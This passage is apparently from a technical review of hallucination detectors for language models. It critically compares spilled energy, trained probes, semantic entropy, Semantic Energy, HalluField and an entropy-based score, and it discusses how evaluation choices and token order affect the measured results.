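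The models did not make these errors themselves. Suppose a model that can add gives the correct last digit, 7, a probability of 0.98 and the inserted digit, 4, a probability of 0.001. The low probability of the 4 is enough to reveal the error. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually given the wrong digit a high probability, so this signal is missing. The experiment therefore shows that spilled energy can be used to detect a total that the model would not have written, which is probably easier than detecting the model's own mistakes.

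*PARALLAX* (2026), a study of detector scores that result from how a benchmark was built, reports a related problem with one of its own methods. The method trains a classifier on a model's internal state just before and just after the answer. When researchers feed the model a finished answer, the "before" state already encodes the text of that answer, so the study marks the method as affected by an artifact. Spilled energy uses no trained classifier and does not have this flaw. But the tests on sums share the underlying weakness, because someone other than the model supplied the wrong answers.

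Many wrong answers in the paper's short examples also look inserted. The method's listed successes include responses that name Pablo Escobar as the painter of the Mona Lisa and the house cat as the largest mammal. Its failures include responses that give Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the moon, 10 as the square root of 64, and AB positive as the universal donor's blood type. Minut and colleagues conclude that the method seems reliable on factual knowledge but sometimes struggles with reasoning and numbers, despite its success on the sums.

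### Finding the answer in a response

The benchmark experiment is more informative because the models wrote the answers themselves. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies contain factual questions, HotpotQA-WC adds supporting text to HotpotQA questions, and Math contains mathematics problems. In Winogrande and Winobias, the models identify which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. In MNLI they judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in IMDB whether a film review is positive or negative.

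In a response such as "The capital of Italy is Rome", only the word "Rome" matters for correctness. To find such words, Minut and colleagues used a procedure that Orgad, Toker and colleagues introduced in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025). If a benchmark has a fixed set of labels, a program searches the response for one of them. For open-ended questions, Mistral 7B Instruct receives the question and the response and copies out the short answer. The program then checks that the copied words occur in the response. If the check still fails after five retries, the program drops the response from the analysis.

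On the benchmarks for which the paper gives a rate, extraction succeeded for between 87.4% (HotpotQA) and 93.6% (Movies) of Mistral-Instruct's responses. The results therefore leave out roughly 6% to 13% of the responses on these benchmarks. Some of these presumably never gave a definite answer, and a practical detector would have to handle them another way.

An answer often has several tokens, each with its own spilled energy, and pooling reduces these values to one score. Minut and colleagues illustrate this with "The capital of Italy is Rome", giving its six tokens the values 1, 0.5, 11, 4, −1 and −3. Pooling by the minimum gives −3, by the maximum 11 and by the mean 2.08. In the experiment, they pooled only over the tokens of the exact answer and preferred the minimum for spilled energy.

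Locating the exact answer raised spilled energy's AUROC to 73.3%, averaged over four models and nine benchmarks, an improvement the paper reports as 24.06%. Without locating the answer, the AUROC was therefore about 49%, no better than guessing, if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative. The logit's AUROC improved by only 9.23%.

The false alarms on punctuation and at the start of sentences help explain this. Every response contains these tokens, and when the score is a minimum or maximum over the whole response, one extreme value can determine it. In a long response with several claims, a user would have to locate each claim before scoring it.

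The Decoder's news article *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math* says the method flags errors more reliably while the model is still generating text. A program can calculate spilled energy one token behind the model, but the benchmark experiment did not test detection during generation, because the search for the answer in each response began only after the response was complete.

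### Average scores

Minut and colleagues compared spilled energy with marginal energy, the logit of the answer tokens, and the probes of Orgad and colleagues, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. They also tried p(true), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true when prompted to judge it. As an error detector, p(true) averaged between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing.

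The table shows the average AUROC over the nine benchmarks, in per cent, with the pooling method in brackets. There are no probe results for the Gemma models.

| Model | Spilled energy (minimum) | Marginal energy (minimum) | Marginal energy (maximum) | Logit (maximum) | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 73.2 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 54.6 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3 base | 68.7 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
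| Mistral-Instruct | 77.5 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Mistral base | 73.9 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-Instruct 4B | 75.9 | 63.0 | 73.3 | 55.8 | – |
| Gemma-Instruct 1B | 68.7 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 56.6 | – |

Spilled energy detects errors better than the logit on all six models, and better than the probes on the four models with reported probe results. But marginal energy, which is computed from a single step and does not test any equation, outperforms spilled energy on two models. It does better on base Mistral with either pooling method, and on the smaller Gemma model with maximum pooling (72.8% to 68.7%).

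Minut and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning improves error detection with spilled energy but can worsen it with the logit. Spilled energy's average rises for both pairs of models in the table, from 68.7% to 73.2% on Llama-3 and from 73.9% to 77.5% on Mistral. Their evidence that tuning can worsen detection with the logit is its fall from 56.9% to 54.6% on Llama-3. On Mistral, however, the logit rises from 49.5% to 63.4%, a larger gain than spilled energy's.

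### Large differences between benchmarks

The averages combine strong results with others close to chance. Across the six models, spilled energy scored 79% to 92% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, 57% to 82% on Math, 50% to 61% on Winobias, 48% to 55% on Winogrande, and 43% to 60% on IMDB.

Minut and colleagues attribute such differences to the energy values, which they describe as sharply peaked on Math and HotpotQA and flatter on Winobias and IMDB. This mostly describes the pattern rather than explaining it. The poor results on the pronoun tasks would fit Nagarajan's suggestion that spilled energy rises when a token leads from familiar text into unfamiliar text. Both candidates already appear in the question, so a model can name the wrong one without producing unfamiliar text.

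Some of the highest scores are also hard to interpret. On MNLI, spilled energy reached 99.97% on base Llama-3, and marginal energy with maximum pooling reached 100.00% on the larger Gemma model. Scores this high more likely reflect a superficial difference between right and wrong answers, such as wording or how often each label was correct, than an almost perfect signal in small models of whether their own inferences are right. The logit's high scores on MNLI with base Llama-3, 92% with maximum pooling and 97% with minimum pooling, would fit this explanation. The paper does not report checking for such a difference.

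### Probes trained on the same benchmark

Each probe figure in the main table is an average over nine probes, one trained on each benchmark. Minut and colleagues describe this as the performance of probes trained on the *other* datasets, but the averages include the probe trained on the test benchmark itself. Their detailed results allow a separation of the two cases:

| Model | Probes from the other benchmarks | Probe from the same benchmark | Spilled energy |
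|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 61.4 | 86.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3 base | 60.1 | 85.1 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 62.8 | 87.3 | 77.5 |
| Mistral base | 59.4 | 83.6 | 73.9 |

So the mistake makes the probes look slightly better at transferring to new tasks than they are, and spilled energy's advantage in that setting is larger than the main table shows. But a probe trained on labelled answers from the same benchmark beats spilled energy by 10 to 16 points on average, and scores higher in 21 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On IMDB with Llama-3-Instruct, the probe scores 96% and spilled energy scores 48%.

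Spilled energy still wins some of these comparisons without training. On Llama-3-Instruct, it beats the probe trained on the same benchmark by about 3 points on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, 7 on Movies and 17 on HotpotQA-WC.

Probes transfer better between similar tasks than Minut and colleagues suggest when they write that probes do only marginally better than guessing outside the dataset they were trained on. On Llama-3-Instruct, a probe trained on TriviaQA scored 74% on HotpotQA, and one trained on HotpotQA scored 78% on TriviaQA. Spilled energy still did better, with 86% on HotpotQA and 87% on TriviaQA. Someone with a few thousand labelled answers to the same kind of question would usually be better off training a probe, but spilled energy is more attractive for factual questions without labels.

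### Pooling also changes the direction of the score

To use a number as a detector, one must decide whether high or low values suggest an error. Reversing this choice turns an AUROC of 80% into 20%, because correctly ranked pairs become incorrectly ranked and vice versa.

In the IMDB results, the pooling method changed whether high or low values counted as signs of error. For marginal energy on Llama-3-Instruct, the AUROC was 85.63% with maximum pooling and 14.37% with minimum pooling, which add up to exactly 100%. The same happens on the other five models, and with spilled energy and the logit wherever the paper gives both methods. An IMDB answer is a single word, and if it is also a single token, its minimum and maximum are the same number. The two AUROCs should then be equal, unless one method treats high values as signs of error and the other low values, in which case they add up to 100%.

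Switching from maximum to minimum pooling therefore changes both the token that supplies the score and the direction of the ranking. On Llama-3-Instruct, spilled energy averaged 73.2% with minimum pooling and 50.1% with maximum pooling, but it is unclear how much of the gap is due to each change. The same problem affects the version scaled by marginal energy, which averaged only 48.9% on Llama-3-Instruct with maximum pooling. On base Llama-3, where the paper uses minimum pooling, the scaled version averaged 68.1%, almost the same as the unscaled version.

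For marginal energy, no single direction works everywhere. With maximum pooling on MNLI, it scored 10.9% on base Llama-3 and 96.0% on base Mistral. Both are strong signals, but in opposite directions, so a user would need labelled answers to know which applied. Spilled energy with minimum pooling is much more stable. Its lowest score across all combinations of model and benchmark was 43.2%, so the chosen direction was never badly wrong.

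Minut and colleagues do not state whether high or low values indicate an error under minimum pooling. In the arithmetic experiment, they report higher values for wrong totals. But the two forms of their definition have opposite signs, so the tables alone do not show whether the successful detector treats high or low values of f(s, x) − L(sx) as a sign of error.

Whether low or high values of spilled energy indicate an error matters because one part of spilled energy is the log-probability of the chosen token. If low values do, the detector is partly an ordinary measure of confidence, but if high values do, its signal has to come from the log-sum-exp.

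A violation of the proposed equality would be a departure from zero in either direction, so values of −3 and 3 would be equally suspect. The detector does not measure the size of the violation in either case, because the pooling rule keeps the sign and ranks −3 below both 0 and 3. In the paper's illustration, the correct answer, Rome, has the value −3. The benchmark results may show that spilled energy carries information about errors, but not that errors come with larger violations.

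In their conference slides, Minut and colleagues state that minimum pooling is best across all methods and models. In their tables, however, marginal energy does better with maximum pooling on both Llama-3 models and both Gemma models. The appendix lists separate scores for the last token of the answer and the token after it, but the two sets of scores are identical on every benchmark, so at least one is probably mislabelled.

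### The logit with the same pooling

The main tables report spilled energy with minimum pooling but the logit only with maximum pooling. The appendix reports the logit with minimum pooling for one model, base Llama-3, where it averages 72.6%, compared with 56.9% for the logit with maximum pooling and 68.7% for spilled energy. Minut and colleagues claim that spilled energy consistently outperforms the logit, but it does not in the one case where both use minimum pooling.

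The benchmarks differ a great deal here too:

| Benchmark (base Llama-3) | Logit (minimum) | Spilled energy (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| HotpotQA | 87.9 | 79.0 |
| HotpotQA-WC | 91.2 | 80.8 |
| Movies | 99.9 | 62.0 |
| Math | 43.0 | 74.4 |
| MNLI | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | 51.7 | 43.2 |
| Winobias | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| Winogrande | 48.5 | 48.2 |

The logit outperforms spilled energy on all four sets of factual questions, the tasks where spilled energy is supposed to be most reliable. Spilled energy has a large advantage only on Math. Without Movies, where the logit leads by 38 points, spilled energy would have the slightly higher average. One model is not enough to decide between the two methods, but the paper reports no minimum-pooled logit results for the other five.

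*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of how models internally represent the truth of their answers, also uses the minimum logit over the exact answer tokens as a baseline, along with the mean and maximum. It treats low values as a possible sign of hallucination. A second group of baselines uses the softmax probabilities of the same tokens.

Minut and colleagues do not report a comparison of spilled energy with the log-probability alone, on the same tokens and with the same pooling. This would be the most direct test of their idea, because only it could show whether the other part of spilled energy, the fall in the log-sum-exp, improves detection. The raw logit is a poor substitute for the log-probability, because adding the same constant to every logit changes it without changing the probabilities.

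### Independent tests

As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have replicated these experiments or used spilled energy as a baseline. *TriLens* (2026) proposes another detector based on a model's internal signals and compares it with six others. The six include perplexity (a standard measure of how improbable a text is to the model) and several trained probes, but not spilled energy.

The evidence also comes only from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. None of the experiments tests spilled energy on the long chains of reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Such a chain can contain many intermediate claims, and it is unclear which of its tokens a detector should score.

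## Detectors that use logits without testing an identity

Some alternatives to spilled energy use the same logits without checking an equation. Most of these detectors treat low confidence as a sign of error. They are the baseline for any identity test, because a residual is worth calculating only if it finds errors that confidence alone misses, or finds the same errors with less computation.

### Token probability and entropy

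Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe the standard scores. The simplest is the probability of the whole answer. Each further token multiplies it by a factor of at most 1, so long answers tend to get low probabilities even when they are correct. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the L tokens of the answer:

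perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log P(token | text before it))

Both scores look only at the tokens the model chose. Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. For one step it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for Paris, Lyon and Nice have an entropy of 0.83, compared with a maximum of log 3 = 1.10. Averaging the entropy over all the steps gives a score for the answer.

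A model's token entropy can be high even when its possible answers all state the same fact. For example, it may always name Canberra as the capital of Australia but split its probability between starting with "Canberra" and starting with "The capital is".

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, removes this uncertainty about wording. The method samples several answers to the same question. A second model checks each pair of answers and groups them together if each implies the other. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that the group probabilities add up to 1. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities.

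Suppose a model gives five differently worded answers, three meaning Canberra and two meaning Sydney, and all five are equally likely. The entropy over wordings is log 5 = 1.61. Grouped by meaning, the answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all five answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero.

It would also be zero if all five meant Sydney. Such cases are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of detectors that combine several signals, found that between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers produced a single group, depending on the dataset. Token probabilities still helped in these cases. On six of seven datasets, a score computed from them had a higher median for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. However, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the median for correct ones.

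Sampling also takes time. Semantic entropy needs several extra answers and a comparison of their meanings, while the log-probability needs only one answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average AUROC on TriviaQA of 82.6% for semantic entropy and 64.6% for the log-probability of the answer. On a set of medical questions the gap was smaller, 70.2% to 62.2%.

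### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to fill the blind spot by going back to the logits. They sample and group answers in the same way, but score a group by its logits instead of its probability. If n is the number of sampled answers, the score of a group is

U = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the answer's tokens)

where the sum runs over the answers in the group. A higher U is a sign of error. The formula divides by the number of all the answers, not just those in the group, so U is minus the group's share of the answers times its average logit. When logits are positive, a group therefore looks more reliable if it is larger or if its logits are higher.

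Ma and colleagues tested the score on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. Its last two columns cover only the questions for which all the sampled answers formed one group. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is 50%.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, one group | Share of wrong answers, one group |
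|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 44 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 25 |
| ERNIE, Chinese questions | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 23 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 14 |

Semantic Energy outperforms semantic entropy in every comparison, but the experiment includes no other published method. On the one-group questions, almost any score with some relation to confidence would beat 50%, and *From Tokens to Semantics* shows that token probabilities are also informative there. Ma and colleagues do not report results with average log-probabilities in place of the logits inside the same groups, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the logits themselves or from using any token-level signal.

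### Equal probabilities, different energies

Logits can add something only through their overall level, which softmax discards. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a model answers two questions with one token each:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 22, 20, 17 | 12, 10, 7 |
| Probabilities | 0.876, 0.119, 0.006 | 0.876, 0.119, 0.006 |
| Entropy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Log-sum-exp | 22.13 | 12.13 |
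| Energy of the first token | −22 | −12 |

If all five sampled answers to each question consist of the first token, no score that uses only probabilities can distinguish the two questions. Semantic Energy gives −22 for the first question and −12 for the second, so it rates the second answer as more suspect.

Whether this rating can be trusted depends on how developers trained the network. Ma and colleagues cite research on classifiers in which logits were higher for inputs resembling the training data than for unfamiliar ones. If that pattern holds, a low overall level of logits would indicate unfamiliar material, as in Nagarajan's explanation of spilled energy. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard training loss does not make logits into energies. They think logits resemble energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network, for instance by penalising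 large weights. (They say the loss does not depend on the *scale* of the logits, but multiplying them all by 2 would change the probabilities. Strictly, the loss does not depend on their level.) Grathwohl and colleagues did not rely on these side effects, because their second training objective acted on the level directly.

Semantic Energy multiplies a group's score by the group's share of the answers, so even a logit shift that is the same for every question can change which answers look safer. Suppose the average logit is 20. A group with all five answers then scores −20 and a group with three of the five scores −12, so full agreement correctly gets the lower, safer score. Subtracting 30 from every logit in the model changes no probabilities, but the average becomes −10 and the scores become 10 and 6, so full agreement now looks less safe.

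### HalluField

*HalluField* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) also uses terms from physics. It defines an answer's free energy F as minus its log-probability, and the answer's entropy as the sum of its token entropies. But it computes both from softmax probabilities, which do not depend on the level of the logits, so the two questions in the table above would get the same values.

The new element is a change in temperature, the number that divides the logits. Raising it makes sampling more random. HalluField asks the question once at a base temperature and again at several higher ones, and then computes

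δU = Σ [T × ΔB + ΔP / T² + ΔS / T²]

where the sum runs over the higher temperatures T. ΔB is the increase in the free energy of the original answer. If the model no longer produces that answer at the higher temperature, the average free energy of the answers it does produce takes its place. ΔP compares the free energy of the new answers with that of the original, but counts a new answer as zero if it is identical to the original. ΔS does the same for entropy, multiplied by the base temperature.

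Vu and colleagues expect δU to be low for hallucinations. They reason that a wrong answer already has high energy, so raising the temperature changes little, whereas it disrupts a stable, correct answer. This does not follow from the arithmetic. With logits of 8, 0 and 0, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the free energy of the first token by only 0.04, because the model is still almost certain. With logits of 1, 0 and 0, the increase is 0.24, and with three equal logits it is zero. The change is therefore small when the model is either very confident or completely undecided, and only experiments can show which pattern dominates in long answers and large vocabularies.

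The experiments covered nine models with up to 13 billion parameters and four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reported AUROCs average 77.6% for HalluField, 77.9% for semantic entropy and 71.6% for entropy without grouping by meaning. HalluField scored higher than semantic entropy in 14 combinations, lower in 18 and the same in four.

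A combined score, δU plus twice the semantic entropy, did better, averaging 79.8% and beating semantic entropy alone in 27 combinations. This suggests that the two measures contain partly different information. But the formula adds δU, which should be low for hallucinations, to semantic entropy, which should be high, so either the explanation or the sign in the published formula seems to be wrong.

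HalluField's main advantage is its speed. It takes about a ten-thousandth of a second per question, compared with 41 seconds for semantic entropy, which needs a second language model to compare meanings. These times exclude generating the extra answers, which both methods require.

### The calibrated entropy score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, need only one answer. They argue that averaging token entropies throws away useful information, since a single very uncertain token can matter more than a slightly raised average. Their calibrated entropy score uses both the mean and the maximum:

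CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

Here F₀(z) is the share of tokens in a reference set of correct answers whose entropy is at most z. For example, if 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.6 and 95% have an entropy of at most 1.5, then F₀(0.6) = 0.70 and F₀(1.5) = 0.95. An answer with token entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 has a mean of 0.6 and a score of √(0.70 × 0.95) = 0.82. An answer with entropies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has the same mean but a score of 0.70.

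An unsupervised version builds the reference set from all answers, right and wrong, so it needs no labels. Villani and colleagues prove that this distorts F₀ only slightly if hallucinations are rare. They also prove that the test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer, assuming that token entropies are independent. They concede that this assumption is not strictly true.

The score was tested on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral 7B, with 500 answers from each model on each of eight question-answering benchmarks. The unsupervised version did better in 67% of its pairwise comparisons with 16 other methods. Its average rank was statistically indistinguishable from the best, even though several of the other methods sample many answers.

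The gain over perplexity is much smaller than these rankings suggest. Villani and colleagues print full scores for two representative models, which average as follows over the eight benchmarks:

| Model | CES (unsupervised) | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.5 | 66.0 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 67.4 | 57.8 |

Half a point is well below the standard deviations of the individual scores, which are about 2 to 6 points. Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers to build F₀ and measure the AUROC. This matters most for the supervised version, because its reference set depends on the labels it is tested against. They also compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies, and the published formula ranked best. If they used that comparison to choose the formula, it would inflate the result a little more.

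Like every confidence measure, the score can miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. Villani and colleagues note that when a model gives a false answer confidently, for example because its training data contained the error, the entropies look like those of a correct answer. The score also detects errors less well in answers of fewer than ten tokens.

### How answer length can flatter a detector

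Villani and colleagues found that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 55.5% on TriviaQA for GPT-4o-mini, while Vu and colleagues found values as high as 84% for some models. The two studies used different models, prompts and rules for marking answers. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that benchmarks define and measure hallucination so differently that scores from different studies are hard to compare.

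Even within one study, the method of marking answers as correct or wrong can favour some detectors over others. Santilli and colleagues examined this with eight detectors, four models, four question-answering datasets and seven automatic marking methods. One of these methods is ROUGE-L, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", recall is 1 because the answer contains the whole reference, but precision is 1/9 because only one of the answer's nine words matches. The F1 score, the usual combination of the two, is 0.2, so ROUGE-L with the common threshold of 0.5 marks this correct answer as wrong.

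The long answer probably also has a low sequence probability, simply because it has more tokens. A detector based on sequence probability would flag it, and the evaluation would count the flag as a success. The detector and the marking rule both wrongly treat length as a sign of error, and their agreement raises the AUROC.

Marking errors unrelated to the detector's score do much less damage. Santilli and colleagues show that such errors only pull every AUROC towards 50%. If 90% of the answers marked correct are correct and 90% of those marked wrong are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 80% would appear to have 74%, and one with 70% would appear to have 66%, so their order would stay the same. When the errors are related to the score, a worse detector can appear to have a higher AUROC than a better one.

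In experiments by Santilli and colleagues, the length of the answer alone was a competitive "detector" under marking rules based on word overlap or on similarity between text embeddings, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness. The researchers also had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them best.

A language-model judge can introduce a shared bias of its own, particularly if the same model also produces the uncertainty score. Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano both as the judge and as one of their ten test models. Their score beat answer length, one of the rival methods, in 85% of comparisons, so length alone does not explain their results. But the maximum entropy in their formula tends to rise with the number of tokens, as do the sums in HalluField, while the minimum that Minut and colleagues take over the answer's tokens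 tends to fall.

### Comparisons with identity-based detectors

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare Semantic Energy, HalluField or the calibrated entropy score with spilled energy or any other directly measured residual on the same answers. Minut and colleagues also did not compare spilled energy with semantic entropy.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. It ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with shared prompts, answers and marking. The detectors include perplexity, length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is trained using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The study found that how well a detector works depends on the task and the model, and that access to a model's internal activations raises the best achievable score without reliably improving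 results. *TRE* (2026) includes the same four methods in tests on diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. These studies can show how well a classifier trained with the negation rule performs against confidence scores. They do not test whether the size of a violation reveals an error, because CCS uses the rule to find a direction in the model's activations and then scores answers by their position along it.

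## One text, two computations: token order and tokenization

The confidence detectors in the previous section need only one way of computing a text's probability, whereas a residual needs two. The second can come from predicting the tokens in another order or from splitting the same characters into different tokens. Changing the order should leave the text's probability unchanged. Different splits can have different probabilities, and the text's probability is the sum over all possible splits.

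### Why the order should not matter

Suppose a text consists of a colour and a vehicle, with these probabilities for the four possible texts:

| | car | bus |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| blue | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In forward order, "red" has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and "car" after "red" has probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the text "red car" has probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. In backward order, "car" has probability 0.5 and "red" before "car" has probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. These step probabilities differ from the forward ones, but their product is the same, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

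Luo, Xu and colleagues prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that this holds for texts of any length and for any fixed order. Each step's conditional probability is a fraction. Its numerator is the joint probability of all the tokens predicted so far, including the new one, and its denominator is the joint probability of the tokens predicted before it. If A, B and C are the first, second and third tokens of a text, predicting them in the order C, A, B gives

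P(C)/1 × P(A, C)/P(C) × P(A, B, C)/P(A, C) = P(A, B, C)

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole text. Perplexity depends only on this probability and the number of tokens, so it is also the same for every order. Unlike the similar cancellation in the argument for spilled energy, this one involves only probabilities.

### Forward, backward and permuted models

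To test whether real networks approach this ideal, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models from scratch using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one for each combination of three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters), three token orders and three random initialisations. The training text was 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. The backward models received each passage in reverse, and the permuted models received it in one fixed, scrambled order.

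Earlier comparisons of this kind had broken the conditions of the proof. Some left out the special token that marks the start of a text, so the models assigned no probability to the first token in each direction. Without that start token, the forward calculation in the example above would give 0.75 and the backward one 0.6, but this difference would not be evidence of incoherence. Others built a new tokenizer from reversed text, so the two models scored different token sequences. Luo and colleagues included the start token and used one tokenizer for all the models.

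The table compares perplexities on 9,413 passages that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Parameters | Forward and backward: correlation | Forward and backward: Cohen's d | Forward and permuted: correlation | Forward and permuted: Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.889 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.995 | 0.42 | 0.930 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.957 | 2.15 |

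Forward models had lower perplexity than backward models, and permuted models had much higher perplexity than either. Cohen's d here is the average difference between two models divided by the standard deviation of the differences across passages. If these differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 means that the forward model has the lower perplexity on about 58% of passages. A d of 0.67 corresponds to about 75%, and a d above 2 to about 98%. The correlations remain high because a passage that is hard to predict in one order is usually hard in the others.

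Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with token order. The smallest forward models, differing only in their random initialisation, had an average d of 0.31 between them, which is more than the 0.19 between directions. At the largest size, the average was 0.14 between forward models and 0.67 between directions. The effect of direction is therefore clear at the largest size but hard to separate from chance at the smallest.

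Luo and colleagues attribute the differences to attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token's prediction depends on each earlier token. The forward and backward models gave most weight to adjacent tokens and to those at the far end of the window. Reversing a text keeps neighbouring words together, so focusing on adjacent tokens works in both directions. Scrambling separates them, and the permuted models spread their attention more evenly, especially in the early and middle layers. This explanation is plausible, but they did not alter the attention patterns to test whether the perplexity gaps would close. The order of the training text could have produced both the attention patterns and the gaps.

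### Disagreement and wrong answers

Luo and colleagues also tested the forward and backward models on BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. In each pair, one abstract is the published version and the other has an altered result. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Both the forward and backward models rivalled or exceeded human experts, and larger models did better. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two directions (p = 0.19). The permuted models could not be tested on BrainBench, because their fixed scrambling works only on passages that fill the window.

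The paper suggests that departures from order invariance might contribute to hallucination and could serve as a diagnostic. It does not test this, and it never compares the size of the disagreement on items a model got right with the size on items it got wrong.

Such a test would need a suitable baseline, because disagreement between two models can predict errors by arithmetic alone. When the models choose different abstracts, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy is 50%. If each model is right on 80% of all items and they disagree on 10%, their average accuracy on the remaining items is 83%. The same is true of two forward models with different initialisations, so changing the token order would be useful only if it flagged errors better than changing the initialisation.

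The experiment also compares separately trained models rather than checking one model against itself. A forward model implies backward probabilities, but computing the probability that a passage ends in a particular token requires summing over every possible text before it. Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate such quantities by sampling for a large body of text. Checking an existing model this way therefore requires a second model trained on the same data in a different token order.

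Right-to-left models can improve answers without any measurement of a residual. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained two of them, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They then reranked a forward model's answers by combining the probability of the answer given the question with the reverse model's probability of the question given the answer. This raised results by up to 6.6% on the 2024 AIME and 15% on the 2023 AMC, both mathematics competitions. The gain does not require the two models to be inconsistent. If they agreed perfectly, Bayes' rule would give

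P(question given answer) = P(answer given question) × P(question) / P(answer)

For a fixed question, the reverse score would then be higher for answers that are more likely after this question than in general. That could be useful even with a perfectly coherent pair.

### One network that can contradict itself

Masked language models, the bidirectional networks that learn to fill in missing words, make it possible to test one network's predictions against each other. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why these predictions can contradict each other by counting free numbers. In the example with colours and vehicles, the joint distribution has three, because its four probabilities must sum to 1. A left-to-right model also has three: the probability of "red", and the probabilities of "car" after "red" and after "blue". A masked model that predicts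 each word from the other has four, because it gives a probability of "car" for each colour and a probability of "red" for each vehicle.

Those four numbers must satisfy one equation. In the table, replacing "blue" with "red" raises the odds of "car" against "bus" from 0.5 to 3, a factor of 6. Replacing "bus" with "car" must raise the odds of "red" against "blue" by the same factor, and it does, from 0.25 to 1.5. If a network gave "red" before "bus" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 and the other three probabilities stayed the same, no joint distribution would have all four as its conditional probabilities.

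Young and colleagues measured this residual by calculating one probability from the others and comparing it with the probability the network gave. In the example, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, and their logarithms differ by 0.69. Over 7,431 sets of four word pairs, the difference was 0.84 for the smaller version of the masked model RoBERTa and 0.79 for the larger. A difference of 0.8 means one probability is more than twice the other.

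Young and colleagues also tested UL2-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The basic method hides only the answer. A variant also hides the last few words of the question but supplies them as the start of the output, so the model has the same information both times. On average, a pair of such methods produced different answers to 14% of the questions. Taking the answer with the highest probability under any of several methods often improved accuracy, so the conflicting predictions contain complementary information. However, they do not report whether the model was wrong more often where its predictions conflicted.

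*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) constructs a joint distribution whose conditional probabilities nearly match those of a masked model. The new conditional probabilities occasionally predicted text better than the originals, which hints that removing contradictions can improve predictions.

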